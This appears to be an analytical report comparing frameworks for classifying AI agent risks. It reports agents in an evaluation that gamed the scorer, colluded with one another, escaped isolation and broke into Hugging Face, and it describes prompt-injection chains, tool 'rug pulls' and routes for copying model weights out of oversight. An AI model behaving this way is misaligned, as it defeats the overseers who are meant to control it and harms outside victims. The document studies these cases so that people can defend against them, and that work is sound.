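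The user supplies facts about the application, such as which agent reads outside input, which tools each agent has and how the agents communicate. Rules then state which facts together make an attack step possible. A rule for the expenses assistant, with its reading and paying roles as two agents, might look like this:

$$\text{wrong payment} \leftarrow \text{false note} \land \text{shared long-term memory} \land \text{payment tool} \land \text{no account check}$$

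If all the conditions on the right side of a rule hold, the program adds the step on the left side to the graph. Other rules can then use that step as a condition. ATAG has a specific label for communication through long-term memory, so it can represent a path that continues in a later run.

ATAG takes information on weaknesses from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built from three papers and their own attacks. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions. Where possible, a record includes how often the attack succeeded. ATAG multiplies the risk scores along each path and ranks the paths by the result.

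Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications that used GPT-4o mini. The first was a trip planner with three agents that ran in sequence. A hostile instruction in the user's request directed the second agent to a malicious website, and the third put a dangerous location in the itinerary. The other application had a coordinating agent and several specialist agents that sorted and answered emails. Hostile emails led it to reveal its internal instructions and then details of private messages.

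ATAG reproduced the attack paths in both cases. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that small weaknesses can combine into serious attacks, and that unchecked messages between agents are critical points. One missing input check was enough to start the attack on the trip planner.

This is weaker evidence that ATAG can find unknown attacks, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote rules for these scenarios that gave the program the steps it needed to reconstruct them. A better test would run it on an unfamiliar application and compare its attack paths with those found by independent testers. The trip planner's agents passed their results directly to one another, so that case didn't test delayed harm through long-term memory.

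The scores also warrant caution. An attack's success rate in a published experiment may differ from its chance of success after two earlier steps in a particular application. When scoring individual agents, ATAG also uses each agent's number of connections to estimate impact, which could badly underrate a payment agent whose only connection leads to the bank. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work.

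### MATRA's study of OpenClaw

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, work in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its possible causes. Their method has four stages:

1. Draw the system's data flows, and list its assets and trust boundaries.
2. Ask the owners how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. Build an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the root, and the branches show what would have to happen and how.
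4. Rate the likelihood of each branch, then combine likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues modelled the threats to a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking business and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can read customers' emails, run commands, send messages and use the business's live database. They identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios. They rated the impact of eight scenarios as high and that of the ninth, the poisoning of long-term memory, as moderate.

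That rating may suit their example, but copying it to the expenses assistant would be risky. The team should put the wrong payment at the root of the tree and the false note on a branch. Rating the poisoned memory as a separate harm could repeat the mistake of rating each layer alone.

The study's main example is a malicious customer who tries to obtain other customers' data through a support email. To succeed, the email has to manipulate the model, and the data has to leave the system. The attack takes place within one turn of the agent, so unlike the false note, it needs no later session. Van hamme and colleagues also examined two threats to the database.

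| Harm | Source | Default risk | Added control | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | A sandbox with no network access | 9 |
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of data hidden in links | 3 |
| Booking platform stops working | Competitor | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| Booking records become wrong | The agent's own mistake | 6 | Read-only database access | 3 |

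Sandboxing, which isolates the commands an agent runs, made no difference to the first score because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so data could still leave by email or chat message. The other controls closed those routes. None of them made the model harder to manipulate, so its likelihood of accepting the hostile instruction stayed high. Van hamme and colleagues therefore argue that limiting what a misled agent can do is more effective than relying on filters to stop every injection.

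In the last row, the developer had asked the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it cancelled paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent that mistake, but it would also stop the agent from doing the task. Another option Van hamme and colleagues suggest is asking a person to confirm changes. That would suit the expenses assistant better, since it has to be able to make payments to do its job.

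These scores come from expert judgement, and the study did not measure how often attacks succeeded before and after each control. The method also gives each scenario the highest impact rating from any source. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate in one table, but score the agent's mistake with the high rating for deliberate damage. With the moderate rating, the default risk would be 4 instead of 6.

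MATRA combines likelihoods differently from the multiplication above. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the likelihood of method $i$ for achieving objective $j$, the likelihood of the whole scenario is

$$L = \min_j \max_i \ell_{ij}$$

For each objective, the team takes the rating of the easiest method. It then gives the whole attack the lowest of those ratings, because the attack fails unless the attacker achieves every objective. This works with ratings such as "low" and "high", which a team can't multiply meaningfully.

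With the invented chances for the hostile invoice, the minimum would be 0.3 instead of 0.06. It would also stay at 0.3 if a control cut the chance of saving the false note from 0.5 to 0.3, although the chance of a wrong payment would fall from 0.06 to 0.036. Van hamme and colleagues warn that the method can also underestimate risk when several moderately likely paths add up to more risk than the easiest one suggests. They recommend looking at all the feasible paths as well as the single score.

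## How should harm be classified when no one instructed the agent to cause it?

The payroll leak and the false invoice both begin with an attacker, and most security taxonomies, such as MITRE ATLAS, assume there is one. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

### The Hugging Face incident

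The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, they worked in isolated environments, with some safeguards off so that the test would measure their full ability. Each agent had permission to attack only its own target.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model. Instead of giving up, many agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal software service. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

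Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on this message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

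OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted solutions to copy. METR infers that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. The two accounts overlap, since 97 of the 100 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. These figures are rough because METR sorted the motives using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and did not have time to check the results closely.

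Neither account reports finding an instruction from OpenAI or an outsider to attack Hugging Face. The agents had not simply misunderstood the task, either. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and at least one refused to join.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident". National Law Review describes this as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, such as those that define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control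 incident but didn't become one.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. In symbols, with $S$ for significant, $U$ for uninstructed and $B$ for a breach of the operator's limits:

$$\text{control incident} = S \land U \land B$$

$$U = \neg(\text{operator directed it}) \land \neg(\text{adversary directed it})$$

The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. Under this rule, the Hugging Face attack is a control incident and the payroll leak is not.

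Some harm that nobody asked for also falls outside the definition. When the expenses assistant misreads an invoice and overpays, it arguably stays within its limits, because it has permission to make payments of that size. So $U$ holds and $B$ probably doesn't. An organisation that recorded only control incidents would miss ordinary mistakes like this one.

The agencies group the practices into five phases:

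| Phase | Practices | Some of the recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need; assess the risk before a run; start only if leaders accept it |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define each agent's scope; watch for unexpected activity; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence; stop the agents involved and pause similar ones; revoke credentials they obtained |
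| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from a verified version; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised; notify the government; share lessons with the public |

For detection, the agencies recommend monitoring four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent), the host machine and the network. A single document thus uses cause to define control incidents, function to organise the response, and layer to place the monitors.

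### Where earlier schemes would put the incident

#### NIST's functions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would turn the incident into a record of missed opportunities. OpenAI's timeline starts well before July:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
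- On 4 July, heavy use by agents put the shared service out of action. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator-level access to it.
- On 7 July, after closing that route, OpenAI resumed the tests. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

Noticing the activity belongs to Measure, deciding whether to continue belongs to Manage, and deciding who may stop a test belongs to Govern. Under this classification, the incident looks mainly like a failure to act on what people had detected.

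Sorting by function obscures what was unusual about the cause, because a human intruder who set off the same alerts would produce nearly the same entries. It also makes it easy to miss that ExploitGym was itself a Measure activity. OpenAI was running it to find out how dangerous its models were, so the risk came from an activity meant to help manage risk.

#### MAESTRO's layers

A MAESTRO analysis would spread the incident over most of the architecture.

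| Layer | What contributed |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Training had rewarded the main model for some kinds of cheating and for probing its surroundings |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agents ran without the instructions and reviews that OpenAI uses in its products |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Flaws in the shared service gave agents a way out of isolation |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The test included tasks that were probably impossible, and early alerts didn't stop it |
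| 6. Security and compliance | Agents found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents with separate tasks shared discoveries and gave each other work |

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In MAESTRO, the tasks belong to layer 5, the models to layer 1 and the messages to layer 7. The risk therefore has no single source in the framework, but there were several layers at which to intervene. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

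All six rows describe OpenAI's test system or how its agents got out of it. They leave out the victim, Hugging Face, which has its own data, servers and monitoring. A team there would need a second diagram, and the attack path would have to run from OpenAI's diagram to Hugging Face's.

#### OWASP's "Rogue Agents"

The last entry in OWASP's Top 10 seems to fit this case, since the agents left their intended scope and did harm. But Auth0's summary of the entry refers to a compromised agent, and nobody had compromised these agents. A team that took "compromised" literally would leave out the year's clearest example of agents going rogue.

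Classifying the incident under this label would rightly emphasise the agents' own behaviour. But the label covers both a single agent that drifts from its task and 700 agents that work together, and it doesn't indicate that broken test questions helped trigger the incident.

#### The MIT repository's causes

The MIT causal taxonomy labels a harm by its cause, intent and timing. The cause here is an AI. Intent is harder to label, because the agents meant to get into Hugging Face's systems, but no one at OpenAI wanted them to. Timing is also mixed. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, was already public.

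"Before deployment" is the most useful of these labels, especially for companies that do most of their risk work just before launch, because an unreleased model can already harm outsiders. Naming the AI as the cause leaves out human decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July.

### Does it matter whether someone instructed the agent?

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed action matters most for repairs. After the payroll leak, the company can delete the hidden text, tighten access to the wiki and look for the person who edited it. After the Hugging Face attack, there was no such person to find, and other agents running the same model might behave the same way. The October practices therefore recommend investigating similar agents and having models from a different family cross-check the facts. They also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that recovery from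 an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. That step would be pointless for the HR bot, which followed a stranger's instruction and learned nothing from it.

Classifying uninstructed harm separately from prompt injection also makes incident counts more useful. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newer models stray from their assigned tasks more often than its older ones. A total that includes prompt injections would also rise whenever attackers sent more hostile emails.

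Responders often have to act before they know the cause. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an agent system was behind them, but not which model. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Explaining why agents misbehave takes even longer, and The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

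BeyondTrust, an identity security company, raised this objection in a sponsored article for the news site BleepingComputer. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises its argument that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent during an incident, but do have its identity, permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust concludes that they should start by asking whose credentials the agent used.

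This is a good argument against making the first response depend on the cause, but a weaker one against recording the cause at all. Responders can stop the agent, revoke its access and save the logs while the cause is still listed as "unknown", then fill it in later. Until then, they should allow for both possibilities by checking other agents that read the same material and others that run the same model. The cause matters more when they decide whether the agent is safe to restart.

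It is also easier to establish that harm was uninstructed than to determine the agent's motive. After weeks of work, OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' motives but agreed that nobody had ordered the attack.

Some cases are hard to classify even with all the evidence. On the message board, agents gave each other assignments, and METR thinks some may have taken these as instructions. In its sample of 100 agents, 25 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The actions of agents who followed such assignments still count as uninstructed, because another agent in the same test is neither the operator nor, on an ordinary reading, an adversary. But if an outsider had planted the first message, the same actions would probably count as instructed. To tell which applies, analysts would need to trace the chain of messages back to its start, which is slow with 70,000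 messages.

An agent can also go beyond what an attacker asked for. If the HR bot emailed the payroll file as instructed and then deleted the log on its own initiative, the two actions in that incident would need separate labels.

Training also complicates classification. OpenAI found that one agent had been rewarded in training for copying a hidden reference answer, which encouraged similar behaviour. A reward isn't an instruction, so the definition still works, but calling the later behaviour "uninstructed" can understate the developer's part in it.

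### Credentials and outside victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also objects that identity and credentials are missing from the four monitoring layers and that the practices leave outside victims exposed.

The Hugging Face incident supports the point about identity. On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related activity led OpenAI to the wider problem. Such activity doesn't belong clearly to the model, harness, host or network. Credentials also connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

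Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop had similar concerns, according to ExecutiveGov. They thought that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services, and that revoking credentials needs more attention. The October practices recommend least privilege and revoking any credentials that agents obtained, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The list of layers, however, leaves credentials out. Adding "identity" as a fifth layer would be a simple fix, and would give one team a reason to watch for an agent using someone else's account.

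The victims are not entirely left out either. The agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if those systems were only a step towards another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. This would cover the customer of the cloud provider Modal whose rented environment the agents used on their way to Hugging Face.

Still, an operator can't notify anyone until it knows that its agents are responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised only three days later that it was probably the source. The practices are mainly for the people who run the agents, so they offer much less to an organisation in Hugging Face's position during those days.

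### NIST's plan for separate guidance

NIST is considering separate guidance for attacks and for other AI failures. According to MeriTalk's account of NIST Internal Report 8621 (IR 8621), which summarises the May workshop, NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that stray from their task during training or evaluation, a description that matches the October practices. The plan has no deadlines.

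The workshop slides for *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) contain an early version of the split. They separate cases where AI is the "object" of an attack, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, from cases where it is the "subject" and its use or failure causes harm. Reward hacking, OpenAI's explanation for the agents' cheating, falls under malfunction in the "subject" category.

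That category also includes deliberate misuse. One example is a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run cyberattacks. If NIST keeps this arrangement, Part B would cover both an agent that a government directs to hack a company and an agent that hacks one unprompted, although the October definition separates them. Responders would need to ask different questions in the two cases, starting with whether there is an account holder to investigate.

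The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit neatly into one part either. It was mainly a malfunction for OpenAI but an intrusion for Hugging Face, which had to close the route and replace its credentials whatever had caused the agents' behaviour. The two-part plan could handle this if NIST let an incident belong to both parts, with each organisation following the advice for its own role.

Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes criteria that can be applied without first settling intent. Its framework evaluates whether people can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it. The institute warns that an organisation that can't do these things may misjudge how far an incident has spread and shut down much more than it needs to. These criteria are useful during incident response, but they wouldn't help a developer work out what to change in the model afterwards.

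### Harm between agents and loss of control

Several schemes have a category for harm that arises between agents: MAESTRO's ecosystem layer, the MIT repository's multi-agent subdomain, and the structural risks group in the 2026 joint guidance. OWASP has entries for insecure communication and cascading failures, but both fit the message board poorly. Insecure communication covers forged or intercepted messages, but these agents mostly wrote to each other openly. They also divided up the work, rather than spreading one fault from agent to agent as in a cascade.

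METR traced much of that work to one coordinating agent. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An analyst who assessed each agent separately would see hundreds of small contributions, some of which seemed self-defeating, and could miss the shared project. The October definition handles this better because it treats the actions of "one or more" agents as a single incident. The record should still include the number of agents, so that readers can distinguish an attack by 700 agents from a lapse by one.

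Loss of control, in its most serious form, would mean that people could no longer stop the agents. The schemes covered here tend to treat this as an extreme case of another category. OWASP's list would put it under "Rogue Agents", and the MIT repository under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction don't include it. NIST's framework calls for a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use, which is sensible but wouldn't help if people could no longer switch the system off.

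In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI succeeded in containing the agents, but it began only on 20 July, 12 days after they first got onto the internet. For most of that time, it didn't try to stop them because it didn't know what they were doing. An incident record could distinguish this from a failed attempt to stop them by noting when the agents left their limits, when someone tried to stop them and whether the attempt worked.

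The October practices come closest to addressing the more serious case when they discuss how an agent could persist. The agencies single out channels through which agents could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. An agent that did either might keep running after its operator shut down the original.

Frequency is a poor guide to this risk. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust's article cites a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or one in 23,501. Incidents were rare, but their rate doesn't measure how severe the worst one could be.

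One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could have become a control incident. The Hugging Face attack was already a control incident, so if it was also a near-miss for something much larger, their categories have no label for that.

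## How well do existing frameworks cover agent risks?

The Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in several taxonomies, but one incident can't show how much of the field a framework covers. Measuring that requires drawing up a list of threats and checking each framework against it. Two groups of researchers each did this in March 2026. One credited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with covering almost half of the threats, and the other credited it with covering none.

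### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The larger comparison is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which covers systems where several agents share tools, memory and messages. Tam Nguyen and two colleagues at Crew Scaler, an organisation whose US charitable status is pending, wrote it in response to a NIST request for information.

The team started from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative model to look for ways to attack each part. For every threat, the model had to generate an explanation of how it differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One reviewer, who holds an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, checked whether they were plausible and in scope, and the team revised or removed the ones that weren't. The team organised the results into 193 main threats in nine categories.

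Each framework got a score for each threat:

- 1 means minimal guidance.
- 2 means moderate, indirect coverage.
- 3 means a direct and specific mitigation.

Coverage is the share of threats with a score of 2 or 3. If $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of threats with those scores,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_2 + n_3}{193}$$

The table shows eight of the 16 frameworks. Some of the counts come from simple arithmetic on the published percentages.

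| Framework | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 98 | 28 | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 111 | 9 | 62.2% |
| ATFAA, with its SHIELD controls | 114 | 6 | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 83 | 19 | 52.8% |
| EU cybersecurity agency's multilayer framework | 96 | 2 | 50.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 84 | 10 | 48.7% |
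| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | 79 | 0 | 40.9% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines | 12 | 0 | 6.2% |

Most of this coverage is indirect. Even OWASP, which has the most scores of 3, offers a specific mitigation for only about one threat in seven.

The 16 frameworks cover non-determinism least well, with an average score of 1.231. These threats arise because an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same task, so passing a test may not predict its later behavior. Data leakage has the next lowest average, at 1.340. Even the highest average, for memory poisoning, is only 1.578.

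Five threats scored 1 in every framework. Three of them concern particular planning methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, so the gap doesn't matter to an organisation whose agents don't use those methods. Another, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is defined only as "other", so it is hard to see how any framework could give specific guidance on it.

### A contradiction in the abstract

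Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category. By their own definition of coverage, this can't be true, because OWASP's overall figure is a weighted average of its coverage in the nine categories and couldn't reach 65.3% if every category were at 50% or less.

The average scores point the same way. Let $c$ be the share of a category's threats that score 2 or 3, and $d$ the share that score 3. The average score is then

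$$m = 1 + c + d$$

Since $d$ can't be larger than $c$, an average of 2 or more means that $c$ is at least one half. The best framework averages 2.00 or more in six of the nine categories. For example, OWASP averages 2.16 for identity and provenance, so it covers at least 11 of the 19 threats in that category.

The abstract may misstate a claim from a figure caption, where Nguyen and colleagues note that no category's average score across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, the level they treat as showing that most frameworks provide meaningful coverage. One framework could still do well even if the group average is low. The results also contain a smaller error, since the text lists OWASP as leading in five categories but the table shows four, one of them a three-way tie.

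### How much the ranking depends on the list

These errors are easy to correct. The threat list is a bigger problem, because it is itself a taxonomy and the way it divides threats affects the scores. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 threats each, together more than half of the total, while injection has seven. A framework that covered every injection threat and nothing else would score 3.6%, but one that covered only the non-determinism threats would score 17.6%. If the team had split injection into more threats, the ranking could have changed even with the same frameworks.

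How the team built the list probably also lowered NIST's score. Its prompts steered the model away from risks already covered in NIST publications, and named the AI Risk Management Framework as one of them. This is reasonable for finding new threats, but it makes the list a poor basis for grading NIST because it leaves out some of the risks on which NIST would have scored best.

The entries also aren't directly comparable. OWASP's is a suite of five documents, including material on MAESTRO. NIST's combines the AI Risk Management Framework with a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which names specific attacks and mitigations that the framework's four functions leave out. So the 48.7% overstates what an organisation would get from the functions alone.

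Some of the threats are also tied to particular products. One of the ten parts of the technical description covers NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, and many threats involve graphics processors and the software that runs models on them. A company that rents its model from a provider can do little about these threats and may not need a framework that covers them.

OWASP's lead is still plausible, because its documents, unlike most of the others, are about agents. The low score for the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines is unsurprising, because they are a set of ethical questions for developers. Differences of a few points in the middle of the table mean much less.

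### Why MCP-38 gives NIST no coverage

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) look at a much smaller target, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. They went through its specification and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each point. They then compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks and research, and kept only those that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. They grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of fix each needs.

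One of the 38 is the "rug pull", in which a tool server behaves well until an agent's owner approves it, then changes its tool descriptions to mislead the model. The protocol gives the agent's software no built-in way to detect the change.

Shen and colleagues rate coverage as "partial" for OWASP's two Top 10 lists and "none" for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They give the NIST framework that rating because it doesn't list operational threats, so an analyst can't use it to label a threat.

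| | Nguyen and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 193, to systems with several agents | 38, to one protocol |
| NIST material | The AI Risk Management Framework and a taxonomy of attacks | The AI Risk Management Framework |
| What counts as coverage | Guidance that helps at least indirectly | Categories that name the threats |
| Verdict on NIST | 48.7% | None |

The rug pull shows how both verdicts can be right. NIST tells organisations to keep monitoring the components they get from suppliers, and a team that did this carefully might notice a changed tool description. This guidance would probably score 2 on the first scale, but it scores nothing on the second because NIST has no category for rug pulls or anything close to them.

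Counting indirect coverage is too generous. It credits the Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework with covering 79 threats, all scored 2, even though the framework contains no specific technical controls. The stricter definition favours whoever wrote the list of threats. Shen and colleagues give MCP-38 full marks for covering its own threats, but any taxonomy would get full marks when scored against its own list.

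The first kind of figure can help a manager judge whether a risk programme would make somebody responsible for a threat, but it is little use to an analyst who has to label an incident.

Neither figure measures whether anyone would detect an attack. Shen and colleagues also checked five security tools against their list of 38 threats. They say the tools together cover at most 18, but their table shows coverage of only ten different threats. Those ten don't include indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instruction arrives in data returned by a tool the agent uses. Both OWASP lists cover that threat, so an organisation could label it correctly in its risk register, use all five security tools, and still not detect it.

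### Do the categories separate real incidents?

High coverage doesn't make a taxonomy useful for sorting. A framework with a single category called "agent risk" would cover everything.

There are now enough real incidents to test the categories. The 2025 edition of OWASP's report on agent security mostly covered plausible threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, ties nearly every category of agent risk to published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breaches. Coding agents account for much of the new evidence and for 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks.

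OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for agents. Knowing that an incident began with prompt injection therefore rules out only four categories, and the other details of the incident are often not enough to determine which of the remaining six applies.

Help Net Security describes several cases that show why:

- **postmark-mcp:** This tool server went through 15 clean versions before its developer added one line of code that sent data out. It is a supply-chain attack in OWASP's list. MCP-38 has separate entries for supply-chain compromise and for rug pulls, and the case fits both.
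- **LiteLLM:** In March 2026, an automated attack program stole a publishing token and used it to release backdoored versions of this package, which dozens of agent frameworks depend on. Users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. This is also a supply-chain attack, but it depended on stolen credentials.
- **Cursor:** This coding agent could run certain commands without asking, because they were on a list of safe ones. A flaw let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that a command on the list ran hostile code. That could be tool misuse or unexpected code execution.

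More precise categories don't necessarily help. In a 2025 attack, a malicious file in a public GitHub repository led a developer's assistant to leak data from private ones. Shen and colleagues argue that no single entry in any existing framework describes this attack adequately, but they cite it as evidence for three of their own entries: indirect prompt injection, the chaining of harmless tools, and data theft through a tool's output.

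Threats fall into more than one category less often than incidents do. In the mapping between MCP-38 and OWASP's Top 10 for agents, 31 of the 38 threats have one OWASP category and seven have two. Agent Goal Hijack is one of the two categories for five of those seven. An entry in a threat list usually describes one step of an attack, while an incident may contain four or five, which would explain the difference. A mapping that gives most threats a single category is therefore weak evidence that a taxonomy will do the same for incidents.

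Even this crosswalk involves considerable judgement. Shen and colleagues write that three of their threats, including the rug pull, have no OWASP equivalent, yet their table gives all three an OWASP category. They also assign ordinary web vulnerabilities to one of their five groups in the text and a different one in the table.

The choice of label can change which risks look common. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running in OWASP's new Top 10 for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this ranking wasn't based on incident counts alone. In the report on agents, by contrast, prompt injection is the technique behind most incidents.

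The two lists cover different systems, which may fully explain why they differ. Alternatively, people may record a leak caused by prompt injection as a data leak. Prompt injection would then look rare in a count of events and common in a count of causes, even if both counts covered the same incidents.

OWASP seems to accept that incidents need more than one label. Its round-up of cases from early 2026 matches each incident to both of its Top 10 lists, according to the website Claw Times.

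### Would two people choose the same category?

Overlapping categories would do less harm if everyone resolved the overlaps in the same way. A standard measure of this is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases that two classifiers put in the same category, and $p_e$ is the share they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

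The two tables in which Zambare and colleagues assigned threats to MAESTRO's layers provide enough data for a rough calculation. They agree on six of the ten threats, and chance alone would produce about 18% agreement, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.51$$

That value is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It comes from one team classifying its own threats, and people who had never met might agree less. With only ten threats, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.14 and 0.88. A hundred cases would narrow the margin of error to roughly ±0.12.

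This measures how consistently one team classified hypothetical threats. A proper test would have several analysts independently classify real incident reports. It could also include language models, which investigators such as METR already use for this kind of work.

The 16-framework comparison needs the same check. Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for agreement between scorers in their account of the scoring, and scorers could easily disagree about whether guidance is "minimal" or "moderate, indirect". NIST's framework covers 94 of the 193 threats, and it would have covered a majority if a second scorer had raised three of its scores from 1 to 2.

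## What is gained and lost by sorting by function or by layer?

An organisation can sort risks by function to learn what work it has to do, or by layer to learn where in the system to look. We can't decide which is more useful from coverage scores, because they depend so much on the list of threats used to calculate them. The two are easier to compare on a concrete change, such as adding a second agent to a working system.

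Suppose the company with the expenses assistant now lets it pay only the accounts in a supplier register that it can't edit. A clerk has to update the register by hand whenever a supplier changes banks, so the company adds a register agent, which reads suppliers' emails and updates their bank details but can't make payments. Neither agent can send money to a thief on its own, but the two can do so together if someone emails false bank details, the register agent enters them and the expenses assistant pays the next invoice.

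### What functions are good for

Sorting by function assigns duties to people, who have to enter the register agent in the inventory, assess its risks and decide whether it may start work. These duties are the same whether the company builds or rents the agent. If the company replaces the agent next year, the duties and NIST's general wording apply unchanged to the new one. Sorting by function also suits audits, because an auditor can ask for the inventory entry, the signed assessment and the test results without knowing how the agent stores its memory.

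This generality has a drawback: each function is a kind of response rather than a threat, so a company can carry out every function and never list the danger that matters. A reviewer could assess the register agent, note correctly that it can't move money, and approve it. The expenses assistant passed its own review months ago and nobody has changed it since, so both files would be complete even if neither listed the danger.

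Defenders of sorting by function can reply that a profile supplies the missing list of risks, as NIST's did with twelve risks for generative AI. This helps with risks somebody has already described, but the team then depends on the list to find threats, and someone has to decide how to divide up the list and update it regularly. A list written for single agents would probably leave out the register problem.

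A better version of the reply is to work out how each duty can fail once agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, do this for the Australian government with four governance practices:

- **Authorisation:** an agent without a permission gets another agent, which has it, to act on its behalf.
- **Attribution:** investigators find no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.
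- **Oversight:** the agents produce more decisions than people can review.
- **Evaluation:** every agent passes its own tests, but the system fails.

The authorisation failure is similar to the register problem, because the register agent can't pay anyone but its entry determines where the money goes. So a scheme built on functions can include threats between agents, provided whoever designs it looks for them.

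### What layers are good for

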